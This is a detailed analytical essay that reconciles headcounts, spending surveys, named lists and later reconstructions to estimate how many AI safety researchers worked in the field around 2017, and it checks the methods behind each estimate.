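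### What the filled cells add up to

The sum more than doubles in two years, from 9–10 to 22–25, but the field may not have grown at the same rate, because the 2018 sum includes CHAI for the first time and no longer includes FHI. MIRI, the only group with a figure for every year, doubled from 7 to 14, partly by hiring engineers. If FHI still had two or three technical researchers at the end of 2018, the sum for that year would be 24–28.

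The spending survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the field the table covers. It implied between 20 and 25 full-time technical researchers in 2016, excluding most of FHI's. Adding FHI's two or three brings the total to between 22 and 28, and the 9 or 10 in the table make up between a third and a little over two-fifths of that. For 2017, replacing the survey's 8 at MIRI with 11 and adding FHI gives between 30 and 36 researchers, of whom the table covers about two-fifths. Both shares compare counts at the end of the year with spending over the whole year, so they could easily be off by several percentage points. The survey's forecast stops at 2017, so the closest comparison for the last column is the list of named researchers made in September 2018.

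Most of the researchers missing from the table were probably at universities. At the end of 2016, Farquhar's figures for the three companies would add only 5 or 6 people, while the university funding in the survey, including CHAI's, could have paid for 8 to 12.

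## Lists of named researchers

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain don't seem to have published the size of their safety teams, but their researchers wrote papers and went to workshops under their own names, so outsiders could list them. Issa Rice began a public database of people in the field in October 2017. SoerenMind, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, made a list of researchers in September 2018, and Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, counted the authors on a research forum in 2020. Their totals run from 37 to 778, mostly because their rules for whom to include differed widely.

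### The September 2018 list

In a 2019 LessWrong thread, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018?*, SoerenMind reported a list of 37 researchers with a safety focus, plus those at MIRI, and counted another 38 people who worked on safety part-time. Most of the researchers with a safety focus were at PhD level or above, and most were concerned with artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

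SoerenMind gave no number for MIRI. Its research staff grew from about 11 to about 14 during 2018, so a reasonable estimate for September is 12 or 13, or about 9 without the software engineers. SoerenMind may have kept MIRI separate because academic rank was a poor guide to who did research there. That November, MIRI told potential applicants that they didn't need a PhD or research experience.

The total also depends on how much the 38 part-timers worked. If MIRI had 12 researchers and the part-timers averaged a quarter of full time, the total is 37 + 12 + (38 × ¼) = 58.5 FTE. In the table, each of the 37 counts as full-time, which SoerenMind implied but didn't state.

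| MIRI's research staff | Without part-timers | Part-timers at 25% | Part-timers at 50% | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (no software engineers) | 46 | 55.5 | 65 | 84 |
| 12 | 49 | 58.5 | 68 | 87 |
| 13 | 50 | 59.5 | 69 | 88 |

The total depends far more on how the part-timers are counted than on the count for MIRI. Counting 13 people at MIRI instead of 9 adds four, while counting the part-timers at 50% of full-time instead of 25% adds 9.5. Counting each part-timer as a whole person would bring their contribution to 38. SoerenMind said only that they worked at "various levels of part-time". If half were professors who gave one day a week and half were students who gave half their time, they would add about 13 FTE, for a total of 62 or 63.

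Excluding part-timers, the count for September 2018 is about 50 researchers. MIRI had about 11 research staff at the end of 2017, and if the other groups grew at the same pace as MIRI over the next eight months, there were between 42 and 45 full-time researchers at the end of 2017. The companies may have grown faster, since their safety teams were tiny at the end of 2016 and could have doubled by hiring a handful of people.

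Adding MIRI's 14 to SoerenMind's 37 gives 51 full-time researchers, a total that can be partly checked against the organisations' own records. MIRI and CHAI's Berkeley branch together had 22 to 25 researchers at the end of 2018, which would be a little under half of the total. The other 26 to 29 would be spread across the three companies, FHI and every other university, which is believable. But this assumes that SoerenMind counted CHAI's doctoral students. If "at least PhD level" meant people who already had a doctorate, many of those students are missing from the 37 and the true total is higher.

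The spending survey is harder to reconcile with the list. With MIRI's figure corrected and FHI's technical staff added, it implied 30 to 36 FTE for 2017. The survey included fractions of academics' time, so it should be compared with the list's 58 to 69 FTE. If the whole field had grown as fast as MIRI, which grew from an average of 9 in 2017 to 12 or 13 in September 2018, the survey's figure would have risen to between 40 and 52. Much of the remaining gap is probably part-time academics without safety grants, whom a list of names can include but the survey mostly missed.

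SoerenMind didn't post the names, so readers of the thread can't check any of this against them. SoerenMind offered to email the spreadsheet and had also shared it in 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety. That group had 400 members by 2020, so many people could have pointed out a mistake, though most were newcomers to the field.

### AI Watch

Rice's database, AI Watch, is open to anyone. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice recalls hearing people say there were only around 60 AI safety researchers in the world, but never seeing a list of them. Rice reasoned that a list of so few people shouldn't be difficult to make. Rice was also deciding whether to work on AI safety and wanted to know who was already doing it.

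The site's inclusion rules are loose, and Rice presents them as best guesses. According to AI Watch, Rice looked for public output on AI safety that was new or that summarised other work in an original way. This could be a paper, a flowchart, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on a blog. Rice also looked for names that kept coming up in discussions or on lists of workshop participants. Rice admitted that a couple of blog posts was a fairly low bar, and worried that the list might come to feel diluted.

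Rice left out funders but included office managers and other general staff, without being sure that this was ideal. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Rice tried to include only the people who did that work, and included everyone where this wasn't possible.

That last rule could greatly inflate the count. Only two or three of the 17 people in FHI's update for the third quarter of 2017 did technical safety research, but someone who didn't know which ones would have had to list all 17. Rice can't have added everyone at DeepMind, because it reportedly had about 700 employees in December 2017, nearly as many people as AI Watch listed in total more than two years later.

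That later total comes from Leech (2020), *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which found 778 people in the database. Leech warned that the number included many false positives, people who worked on other catastrophic risks or were no longer active. Leech dated the last big update to 2018, but contributors have kept working on the site, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, records a change to its files in January 2026.

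The 778 therefore can't serve as a count for 2017 or any other year. A 2017 figure would have to include only people whose positions covered a chosen date, and Rice had left many start and end dates blank because they were hard to find. Contributors looked for them in archived team pages, on LinkedIn and in blog posts. The instructions for contributors to AI Watch include a search for anyone who seems to hold two current positions at the same organisation, which often means that an end date is missing. But the search would miss a researcher who held only one position and left it without anybody noticing, so that person would still appear to be on the staff.

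For *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), 80,000 Hours took the number of staff and researchers that the AI Watch database listed for each organisation and used judgement to estimate how many worked directly on the problem in 2022. It estimated 196 FTE in technical safety, with a 90% confidence interval from 76 to 536. 80,000 Hours warned that the figure could be too low if AI Watch was missing organisations, or too high if it counted people twice or included people who had left.

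### Authors on the Alignment Forum

Leech also counted the people who had posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. There had been 94 since late 2018, and Leech knew 37 of them to be full-time. Both numbers are from after 2017, since *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) reported that the forum opened on 29 October 2018, after two months of public testing. The count runs into 2020, so it includes everyone who posted over more than a year and a half.

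It is a coincidence that Leech and SoerenMind both arrived at 37. SoerenMind's count excludes MIRI, while Leech's includes any full-time MIRI researcher who had posted. Leech's figure is also a minimum, because some of the other 57 authors may have worked full-time without Leech knowing.

According to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum had only about 50 to 100 members who could post directly, and working professionally on alignment, even very well, was not enough to become one. Other people's writing appeared there when a member or an administrator promoted it from LessWrong. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed posts or comments. The forum's count therefore ranges from about 50 people to several hundred, depending on whether we include members, authors or everyone who ever left a comment.

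Counting authors would miss most of MIRI's research staff in 2018 and include four people who weren't on the staff. MIRI's review of that year groups many of its research posts under six authors. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant were on the research staff, Alex Appel and Alex Mennen were summer interns, and Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy were research associates. The review also credits results to two other staff members, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but they had not yet written up one of these results, and Demski had written the explanation of another. MIRI had about a dozen research staff that year, and more of their work stayed private than Garrabrant had expected.

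Short programmes could also inflate the number of authors. In the summer of 2018, MIRI helped run a two-and-a-half-week course for about 30 people, which ended with a burst of blog posts by participants. The course took up about 75 weeks of participants' time in total, or 1.4 FTE, but each participant who published something could have been included as an author in one count and as an entry in another.

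Leech gave two more figures from overlapping lists: the membership of the 80,000 Hours group and the number of AI researchers in an annual review for donors. Together with SoerenMind's, the counts look like this:

| Who is on the list | Period | People |
|---|---|---|
| SoerenMind's researchers with a safety focus, without MIRI | September 2018 | 37 |
| SoerenMind's part-timers | September 2018 | 38 |
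| Forum authors whom Leech knew to be full-time | late 2018 to 2020 | 37 |
| All forum authors | late 2018 to 2020 | 94 |
| AI researchers in the donors' review who published that year | 2019 | about 110 |
| Members of the 80,000 Hours group | 2020 | 400 |
| Everyone in AI Watch | 2020 | 778 |

The large numbers come from lists that included people who had produced little or no research. SoerenMind's list is the most useful for this question because it is the only one from around 2017 that separates full-time researchers from part-timers, although it is also the least public.

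### Checking the names

Readers can check a list of named researchers and say who is missing, which they can't do with a bare total. In 2022, for example, a commenter on McAleese (2022), *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers*, complained that AI Watch had left out five researchers, including John Wentworth and Mark Xu, and four organisations. The complaint was specific enough that Rice could have fixed every omission, but it doesn't show how complete the database was for 2017.

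Names also let readers remove duplicates. Armstrong would appear under both FHI and MIRI, so a reader would know to count Armstrong once. AI Watch's contributors could search for people with the same surname at one organisation to catch someone listed as both Alex Ray and Alexander Ray.

The same problem arises when people combine different kinds of lists. McAleese found that about 80 people had posted on the Alignment Forum in six months of 2022. A commenter objected that most forum authors already worked at organisations in McAleese's table, so adding them would count them twice. McAleese then looked up the authors one by one to find those who belonged in a separate row, which would have been impossible with only the two totals.

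Some people are hard to find by name. Rice noted that most organisations didn't list interns on their team pages, and that AI Watch was also missing individual researchers and former staff.

People in training are easy to miss too. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to support skilled people for three to six months while they retrained for alignment work, and MIRI had made two of these grants by September. The recipients might have worked full-time on alignment without an employer in the field or any publications, in which case a list compiled from papers and team pages would have missed them. Whether they already counted as alignment researchers is debatable.

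Lists also miss most adjacent research, because someone who never mentioned AI safety would have had little chance of getting into AI Watch.

### Could an outsider count the field by hand?

People in the 2019 thread disagreed about how easy it was to count researchers. One estimated that there were about 10,000 capabilities researchers, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on attendance at two large machine-learning conferences. Raemon, who had started the thread, said AI safety was different because it was probably possible "to just literally count the researchers by hand."

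Filan, who had just estimated the size of CHAI's Berkeley branch, thought this was probably not true of the average LessWrong reader, or even of someone fairly interested in alignment. Many organisations didn't make clear how many people they had or which team each person was on. Most outsiders wouldn't know how many interns or new doctoral students CHAI took on each year. Filan wasn't confident of naming everyone on OpenAI's safety team without someone to correct mistakes.

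Filan seems to be right about completeness. If a researcher at CHAI, in the same metropolitan area as OpenAI, couldn't reliably name OpenAI's safety team, a stranger working from web pages would do worse. But SoerenMind found 75 people outside MIRI, so a determined counter could find much of the field. The people missed would mostly have been interns, new students and recent hires, and adding a dozen of them would raise the full-time total from about 50 to a little over 60.

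Raemon replied that the count didn't have to be trivial, and took up the idea that someone from each organisation could report an approximate number for others to add up. That would deal with the secrecy, since insiders can give the size of a team without naming its members. But each insider would have to decide whether to include students, engineers and associates, and whoever added up the numbers couldn't tell whether people with several affiliations had been counted more than once.

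## Round figures given by people who knew the field

People who knew the field gave approximate numbers for the whole field, but they rarely explained how they got them. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) wrote for 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe. The news site Vox put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50. According to McAleese, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in 2022 that there had been about 30 researchers in 2017. In 2025 Filan recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015.

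| Who gave the figure | When | Year it describes | Figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | 2017 | 2017 | fewer than 100 | probably technical and strategy |
| Vox | December 2018 | probably 2018 | about 50 | full-time technical |
| Todd | 2022 | 2017 | about 30 | probably technical |
| Filan | 2025 | 2015 | at most 30 | research on existential risk from AI |

These four statements conflict much less than they seem to. Wiblin and Filan gave upper limits, while Vox and Todd gave estimates. A field with 20 technical researchers in 2015, 30 in 2017 and 50 at the end of 2018 would fit all four.

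### Fewer than 100

Wiblin attached the same endnote to the headcount and to the statement that the world would spend $9 million on the problem in 2017. That sum and the $3 million Wiblin gave for 2015 match the totals in Farquhar's spending survey. Wiblin did not describe a count of people. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* had based its argument that the problem was neglected on funding alone, which it put at well under $10 million a year.

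Wiblin therefore probably derived his figure from the $9.09 million, which would pay for at most 91 people if the average person cost at least $100,000 a year. He had also interviewed Bostrom, Leike, Soares, Brundage and Dewey, who between them worked at or funded several of the main groups and could have caught a large error.

The limit probably covers strategy research, since the $9 million includes it and Wiblin recommended both technical and strategy research as ways to work on the problem, with publicity as an indirect contribution. It is less clear whether "directly working on the problem" covers office staff. Wiblin thought that even at a research organisation, around half of the staff did other essential tasks, so 60 researchers might have 60 such colleagues. Counting them would put the total over the limit.

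Wiblin's limit of 100 is safe if it refers to full-time equivalents. Converting the whole $9.09 million into people at the same rates gives 48 to 64 FTE, including ethics and outreach. The headcount was much closer to the limit. SoerenMind's list implies 84 to 88 technical people in September 2018, including part-timers, and FHI alone had nine people working mainly on AI strategy a year earlier. Technical and strategy researchers together may well have passed 100 by late 2018, and they may not have been far below it when Wiblin wrote.

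In 2022 McAleese described 100 full-time researchers as the generally accepted order of magnitude, whereas Wiblin had given 100 as an upper limit. McAleese also cited a presentation that put the number of full-time technical alignment researchers below 100 in 2021, the same limit Wiblin had given four years earlier for a broader group.

Andrew Critch also used Farquhar's database, tallying its spending figures for *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, though he noted that Farquhar's definition of alignment research was much broader than his own. With a world economy of roughly $76 trillion, the percentage in the title comes to about $7.6 million, which is between Farquhar's totals for 2016 and 2017. Critch's figure and Wiblin's very likely share one source, so they probably aren't independent evidence for each other.

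### Vox's figure and its date

McAleese listed Vox's figure of 50 as an estimate for 2020, but the article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, came out in 2018. The link in the EA Handbook (2020), a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, contains the date 21 December 2018, and TheWAY (2018), a blog, posted a copy six days later. The confusion may have come from the Handbook's own entry, which dates from November 2020. Unless Vox added the figure in a later revision, the figure describes the end of 2018.

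The field's apparent growth depends heavily on when it reached 50 researchers. If there were 30 researchers in 2017 and 50 in 2020, the field grew by about 19% a year. If it reached 50 in 2018, it grew by 67% in one year.

McAleese did not say where Vox got the number. It is close to the total implied by SoerenMind's list, about 50 full-time technical researchers three months earlier. Vox could have got the figure from someone who had seen that list, in which case the agreement adds no evidence. If Vox asked someone who had made their own estimate, the figure is decent support for a total of about 50.

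### Two recollections

Todd gave the figure of 30 in a Twitter thread arguing that AI safety had not become saturated. McAleese summarised the thread as estimating about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. When McAleese published a longer estimate that September, Todd replied that the thread had been off the cuff and had missed the last year of growth. Todd's newer figure was 300 technical researchers, which Todd thought was more likely too high than too low.

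Growth during the missing year can't explain all of a threefold revision. Even if the field had grown by half that year, 100 would have become only 150, which is half the revised figure. The rest must come from groups and people Todd forgot in the thread, a looser rule about who counts, or an overestimate in the newer figure. If the 2017 figure of 30 were also too low by a factor of two, the true number would be 60. The error for 2017 was probably smaller, because it is easier to remember everyone in a field with five or six main groups than in one with twenty.

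The best-known groups come to nearly 30 people. MIRI's 11, FHI's two or three, the companies' 7 from Farquhar's forecast, and the 3 to 5 that CHAI's forecast budget would have paid for add up to 23 to 26. Todd's number is believable as a recollection of these groups, but it allows for few people at the many small university projects and is well below the 42 to 45 full-time researchers that SoerenMind's list implies for the end of 2017.

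Combining Todd's figure of 30 for 2017 with the newer figure of 300 for 2022 would badly distort the trend. It would imply growth of about 58% a year, compared with about 27% if the 2022 figure is 100. The 30 and the 100 at least came from one person using the same rough method on the same occasion.

McAleese found two other estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers in 2022, one post giving 100 to 200 and another about 150. Including Todd's two figures, estimates for that year vary threefold, even though the people who made them followed the field closely and could look up current team pages. Todd's figure for 2017, which he recalled five years later, deserves at least as much doubt.

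A later reconstruction estimated about 50 full-time equivalents for 2015. Filan, who remembered the field from that time, thought this was too high and would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing what Filan then considered research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Filan also asked who was being counted, and the reconstruction's author agreed that the estimate was too high.

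This figure is a ten-year-old memory that depends on one person's idea of what qualified, and it may include strategy research. But it agrees with the spending survey. Farquhar's figures imply about 9 technical researchers in 2015, and the $0.93 million for strategy would have paid for another 6 to 9 people at the university rates. The total of 15 to 18 is well below Filan's limit.

Filan seems to have relied on personal memory, so this figure is the most independent of the four, but it is only a maximum and is for the wrong year. Todd and Wiblin were both at 80,000 Hours when they wrote, so Todd had very likely seen Wiblin's limit and perhaps the survey behind it. The four published numbers therefore represent perhaps two or three separate judgements about the size of the field.

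### The argument from neglectedness

Wiblin, who wanted to persuade readers to consider working on the problem, argued that because so few resources had gone into it, the easiest and most useful discoveries were still available and early progress should be quite rapid. Returns generally diminish as a field grows because each new researcher takes the best remaining problem.

Wiblin's own estimates allow a simple example. Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%. Suppose that every doubling has this effect, whatever the starting size. With 30 researchers, a doubling takes 30 more people, and with 100 it takes 100 more. For a field of N researchers, one more person then reduces the risk by

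1% × log₂((N + 1) ÷ N)

| Researchers already in the field | Reduction in the risk from one more |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.047% |
| 50 | 0.029% |
| 100 | 0.014% |
| 300 | 0.005% |

These are percentages of the risk. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. If it was 5%, the thirty-first researcher would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 42,000 and the hundred-and-first by about 1 in 140,000. A new researcher would therefore be more than three times as valuable if the field had 30 people rather than 100.

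The difference between 30 and 100 might still not change anyone's decision. If 10,000 people already worked on an equally important problem, and doubling the effort there did just as much good, one more person would do about 330 times as much good in a field of 30 as in that larger field, and about 100 times as much in a field of 100. The smaller field would be much the better choice in both cases. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, took a similar view of a later revision from 300 to 400, which did not seem large enough to affect decisions much.

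The weak point is the assumption that every doubling helps equally. A very small field can be a bad place to do research because it has few supervisors and no settled problems to give newcomers, so the thirty-first researcher might achieve less than the hundredth. Wiblin partly allowed for this by arguing that even if useful research were not yet possible, people could build a community that would be ready when it was. Wiblin also suggested that a solution might need insights that come one after another, in which case starting early matters more than having many people at once.

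Wiblin apparently did not use the headcount in the formal rating, which gave the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and cited annual funding of $10 million. Yet Wiblin also believed that the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, which would make the number of people a better measure of what the field lacked. The headcount appears in the introduction, where readers choosing a career could easily see what joining a group of fewer than 100 might mean.

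A commenter on Hilton's estimate worried that using such figures to emphasize how neglected the field was would give AI researchers who were becoming concerned on their own the impression that they didn't count. Leech objected in 2020 that such figures ignored relevant work by academics.

### How many people worked on capabilities

Advocates often compare the safety headcount with the number of people doing capabilities research, which is far less certain. The estimate in the 2019 LessWrong thread was 10,000, with a margin of a factor of ten either way (1,000 to 100,000). It was based on a few rough indicators. In 2018, about 8,500 people attended the NeurIPS machine-learning conference and about 4,000 attended ICML. Google AI had about 2,000 researchers, and DeepMind reportedly had about 400 staff with doctorates. These groups overlap, many of the people in them only applied existing methods,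 and many other researchers belonged to none of them.

In a 2022 thread, Todd gave a figure of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers. McAleese thought the number was far lower, because only people who advance the state of the art should count. Some of the increase since 2019 was surely real, but a tenfold rise in three years is hard to believe, and a difference in definition probably explains most of it.

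The number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher therefore covers a huge range:

| Capabilities researchers | If 30 worked on safety | If 50 did | If 100 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 333 | 200 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 3,333 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The safety figures differ by a factor of 3.3 and the capabilities figures by a factor of 100, so a ratio of 1 to 1,000 depends mostly on a guess about capabilities.

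Many comparisons also use a stricter definition for safety researchers than for capabilities researchers. Conference attendance includes students and people who came to recruit, whereas Vox's figure of 50 was for full-time technical researchers. A loose definition for both groups would give a ratio of about 1 to 13, based on AI Watch's 778 people and 10,000 capabilities researchers.

Wiblin avoided the problem in 2017 by comparing spending. Wiblin wrote that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up the development of machine intelligence as on making it safe. With $9 million a year going to safety, that implies more than $900 million a year on speeding up development. Wiblin also wrote in the same article that billions went into making AI more powerful. Even $2 billion would be more than 200 times the safety figure, so "over 100 times" was cautious.

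The ratio also supports an argument separate from diminishing returns. In the example above, the value of one more safety researcher depends only on how many there already are. The number of people working on capabilities matters if there is a deadline, because more of them might build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. Wiblin also made this argument, warning that catastrophic accidents would become much more likely if AI advanced without enough work on control. A ratio is a crude measure of that danger, since nobody knows how many safety researchers it takes to keep up with a thousand people working on capabilities.

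80,000 Hours later published much larger totals, but only part of the increase came from growth in the field. Its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that around 300 people worked directly on the problem, about two-thirds of them on technical research. 80,000 Hours raised the total to 400 in December 2022, and Hilton explained the next month that this reflected a better estimate rather than notable growth. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimated a few thousand, but that total covers the most important risks from advanced AI and isn't limited to organisations that call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives about 1,000 for alignment and control alone.

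## Later reconstructions from founding dates and current staff

McAleese counted the field in 2022 and again in 2025, and each time extended the count back over earlier years, including 2017. Almost none of the data describe 2017 itself. McAleese took each organisation's founding year and its number of staff at the time of the count, then used a rule to fill in the years between. For 2017, the 2022 data give about 39 technical researchers and the 2025 data give 110. The increase comes from a change in the rule, not from finding many more people.

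### How McAleese built the two lists

For the 2022 count, McAleese listed organisations working on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. The best source was a web page naming an organisation's researchers, followed by asking someone who worked there, counting the people who wrote its papers and posts, and lastly LinkedIn's employee numbers. "Researcher" included engineers and analysts. The technical total was 277, of whom 80 were in a row called "Other" for people on the Alignment Forum who worked at none of the listed organisations, including students and participants in training programmes.

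McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has a much longer list of organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, shared data on some of them, and McAleese found others with web searches and an AI research tool. To estimate staff, McAleese looked at each group's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". The technical table has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTE. The printed total of 645 seems to date from before McAleese removed a duplicate entry. Only 11 rows have a founding date of 2017 or earlier, so most of the list has no effect on the 2017 figure.

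### The straight-line rule of 2022

In 2022 McAleese assumed that every organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its current size. For an organisation with N researchers in 2022 that began in year F, the rule gives

researchers in 2017 = N × (2017 − F) ÷ (2022 − F)

DeepMind had 20 safety researchers in 2022 by McAleese's estimate, and the table dates the company to 2012. By 2017 it had existed for five of the ten years, so the rule gives it half of 20, or 10. Seven rows in the growth table began by 2017:

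| Organisation | Founded | Staff in 2022 | Fraction reached by 2017 | Estimate for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 15 | 17/22 | 11.6 |
| FHI | 2005 | 10 | 12/17 | 7.1 |
| DeepMind | 2012 | 20 | 5/10 | 10.0 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 30 | 1/6 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 20 | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2016 | 8 | 1/6 | 1.3 |
| David Krueger's group | 2016 | 7 | 1/6 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 110 | | 39.5 |

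The staff numbers in this growth table are slightly out of date even for 2022. After readers objected, McAleese lowered the numbers for MIRI from 15 to 10 and for CHAI from 30 to 25 in the main table but did not update the growth table. With the corrected numbers, the 2017 total falls to about 35.

The growth table also lists 50 people for the Alignment Forum, which it dates to 2018, the year the forum opened. The rule therefore gives no independent researchers for 2017, although some people who later posted there were surely already working on alignment.

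McAleese gave each organisation a 95% confidence interval for 2022, with wide intervals for the larger groups: 5 to 60 for DeepMind, and 5 to 50 for both CHAI and OpenAI. Applying the formula to all seven lower bounds gives about 13 researchers in 2017, and applying it to all seven upper bounds gives about 87. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so this range overstates the uncertainty about the staff numbers. But it leaves out any error in the straight-line assumption, which could be just as large.

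McAleese then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals and found growth of 28% a year since 2000. The curve reaches about 200 in 2022. Working backwards from there at that rate gives about 58 for 2017, about 50% more than the 39 obtained by adding up the organisations' rows.

### The constant rule of 2025

The 2025 analysis uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it began. It lists 30 researchers at DeepMind in 2025, so it also counts 30 in 2017 and in 2010. The next table shows the 11 relevant rows and, for comparison, straight-line estimates for the same list, calculated using the earlier formula with 2025 in place of 2022.

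| Organisation | Founded | Constant rule, 2017 | Fraction reached by 2017 | Straight-line rule, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 10 | 17/25 | 6.8 |
| FHI | 2005 | 10 | 12/20 | 6.0 |
| DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 7/15 | 14.0 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | 1 | 6/14 | 0.4 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 | 3/11 | 1.4 |
| David Krueger's group | 2016 | 15 | 1/9 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 15 | 1/9 | 1.7 |
| CHAI | 2016 | 10 | 1/9 | 1.1 |
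| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 2016 | 9 | 1/9 | 1.0 |
| Truthful AI | 2016 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.3 |
| CORAL | 2017 | 2 | 0/8 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 110 | | 34.4 |

MIRI and FHI are listed as closing in 2024. Ending their lines in 2024 instead of 2025 would raise the straight-line total only from 34 to 35.

With two lists and two rules, there are four possible totals for 2017:

| | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
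| Straight-line rule | 39 | 34 |
| Constant rule | 110 | 110 |

The longer list lowers the estimate by five under the straight-line rule and does not change it under the constant rule, so the whole rise from 39 to 110 comes from the choice of rule.

Both lists total 110 by coincidence. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese lowered the figures for MIRI by 5, CHAI by 20 and OpenAI by 5, a total reduction of 30. McAleese also raised the figures for DeepMind by 10, Krueger's group by 8 and Steinhardt's group by 1, and added four new rows (GoodAI, Truthful AI, CORAL and Yampolskiy) totaling 11, for a total increase of 30.

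McAleese later described the 2022 rule as starting each organisation with one researcher instead of zero. This matters most for young groups, which would otherwise be close to zero in 2017. This version of the rule raises the 2017 total to 44 with the 2022 list and 42 with the 2025 list, both still far below 110.

The same problem affects the 2025 count of non-technical staff, which covers policy, governance, advocacy and some forecasting. Ten of the groups it lists had started by 2017. They add up to 114 FTE under the constant rule and about 20 under the straight-line rule. Neither total includes FHI, where nine people worked mainly on AI strategy in the autumn of 2017, because the table doesn't list it.

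### Checking single rows against the time

For the five best-known groups, there is some evidence from around 2017 to set against the reconstructions:

| Organisation | Straight line, 2022 list | Straight line, 2025 list | Constant, 2025 list | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 11.6 | 6.8 | 10 | 11 (end of 2017) |
| FHI | 7.1 | 6.0 | 10 | 2–3 (2017) |
| DeepMind | 10.0 | 14.0 | 30 | 3–4 (end of 2016) |
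| OpenAI | 3.3 | 1.7 | 15 | about 1.5 (end of 2016) |
| CHAI | 5.0 | 1.1 | 10 | 3–5 (2017 budget forecast) |
| Total | 37.0 | 29.6 | 75 | 21–25 |

The largest error in all three reconstructions is for DeepMind. Farquhar's figure is three or four people, while the constant rule gives about eight times as many and the straight lines about three or four times as many. The straight lines are too high because they start at the company's founding, years before most of its safety researchers arrived. If they started in 2016, both lists would give 3.3 researchers for 2017 (20 ÷ 6 and 30 ÷ 9), close to Farquhar's figure.

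The 2017 estimate for DeepMind also depends on the estimate of the team's current size. In 2025 a commenter thought the team had at least 40 people. If McAleese raised the current figure from 30 to 40, the 2017 estimate would rise from 30 to 40 under the constant rule and from 14 to about 19 under the straight-line rule, without any new evidence about 2017.

The error in the FHI estimate comes more from who was counted for 2022. McAleese's figure of 10 allowed for scholars and affiliates, but a commenter who checked FHI's website found only two people in its AI safety group and perhaps four doing technical alignment research. If the 2022 figure is four, a straight line from FHI's founding gives 2.8 for 2017, which agrees with FHI's own descriptions of its staff.

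The 2022 version's estimate for MIRI is accurate only with a staff figure of 15, which McAleese had already corrected to 10. With 10, the estimate drops to 7.7. A straight line can't fit MIRI's history with either figure, because its research staff approached 20 by early 2020 and had fallen to about 10 by 2022.

The constant rule does well for CHAI, at least in 2018. It gives 10 researchers, and Filan estimated 8 to 11 at the Berkeley branch that year. The straight line on the 2025 list gives only 2.2. Academic centres may well grow for their first few years and then stay about the same size, a pattern McAleese thought a straight line would fit badly.

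The constant rule also counts groups that did not yet exist. It puts 15 people in David Krueger's group at Cambridge in 2016, when Krueger was still a doctoral student. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021), described Krueger as "newly appointed" at Cambridge and the research group as new. The same report called CHAI the only academic laboratory with a critical mass of people in technical safety, yet the constant rule makes Krueger's group one and a half times the size of CHAI in 2017.

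Steinhardt's group probably has the same problem. Both lists date it to 2016, but Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a December 2019 Open Philanthropy grant of $1,111,000 over three years that would allow Steinhardt to fund students. The grant doesn't rule out an earlier group, but it makes a team of nine in 2016 hard to believe. Truthful AI is Owain Evans's organisation, and Evans was at FHI in 2017. According to the biographical article *Owain Evans*, Evans has been based in Berkeley since 2022 and founded Truthful AI there. The 2025 list therefore counts Evans twice in 2017, once at each organisation, and includes two colleagues who had not yet joined.

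McAleese said in 2022 that the dates for Krueger's and Steinhardt's groups were "rough guesses" but thought the model was fairly robust to errors in them. That was true under the straight-line rule, where the two groups contribute only 2.5 of the 39 researchers, but under the constant rule they contribute 24 of the 110.

Correcting a few rows lowers the larger total from 110 to under 40. Removing the 27 people in the three groups, then adding back Krueger and Steinhardt as individuals, leaves 85. Reducing DeepMind from 30 to 4 leaves 59, reducing OpenAI from 15 to 1.5 leaves about 45, and reducing FHI from 10 to 3 leaves between 38 and 39. This isn't a proper estimate, because it keeps the constant rule's figures for everyone else, but it shows that most of the 110 came from a few rows that evidence from the time contradicts.

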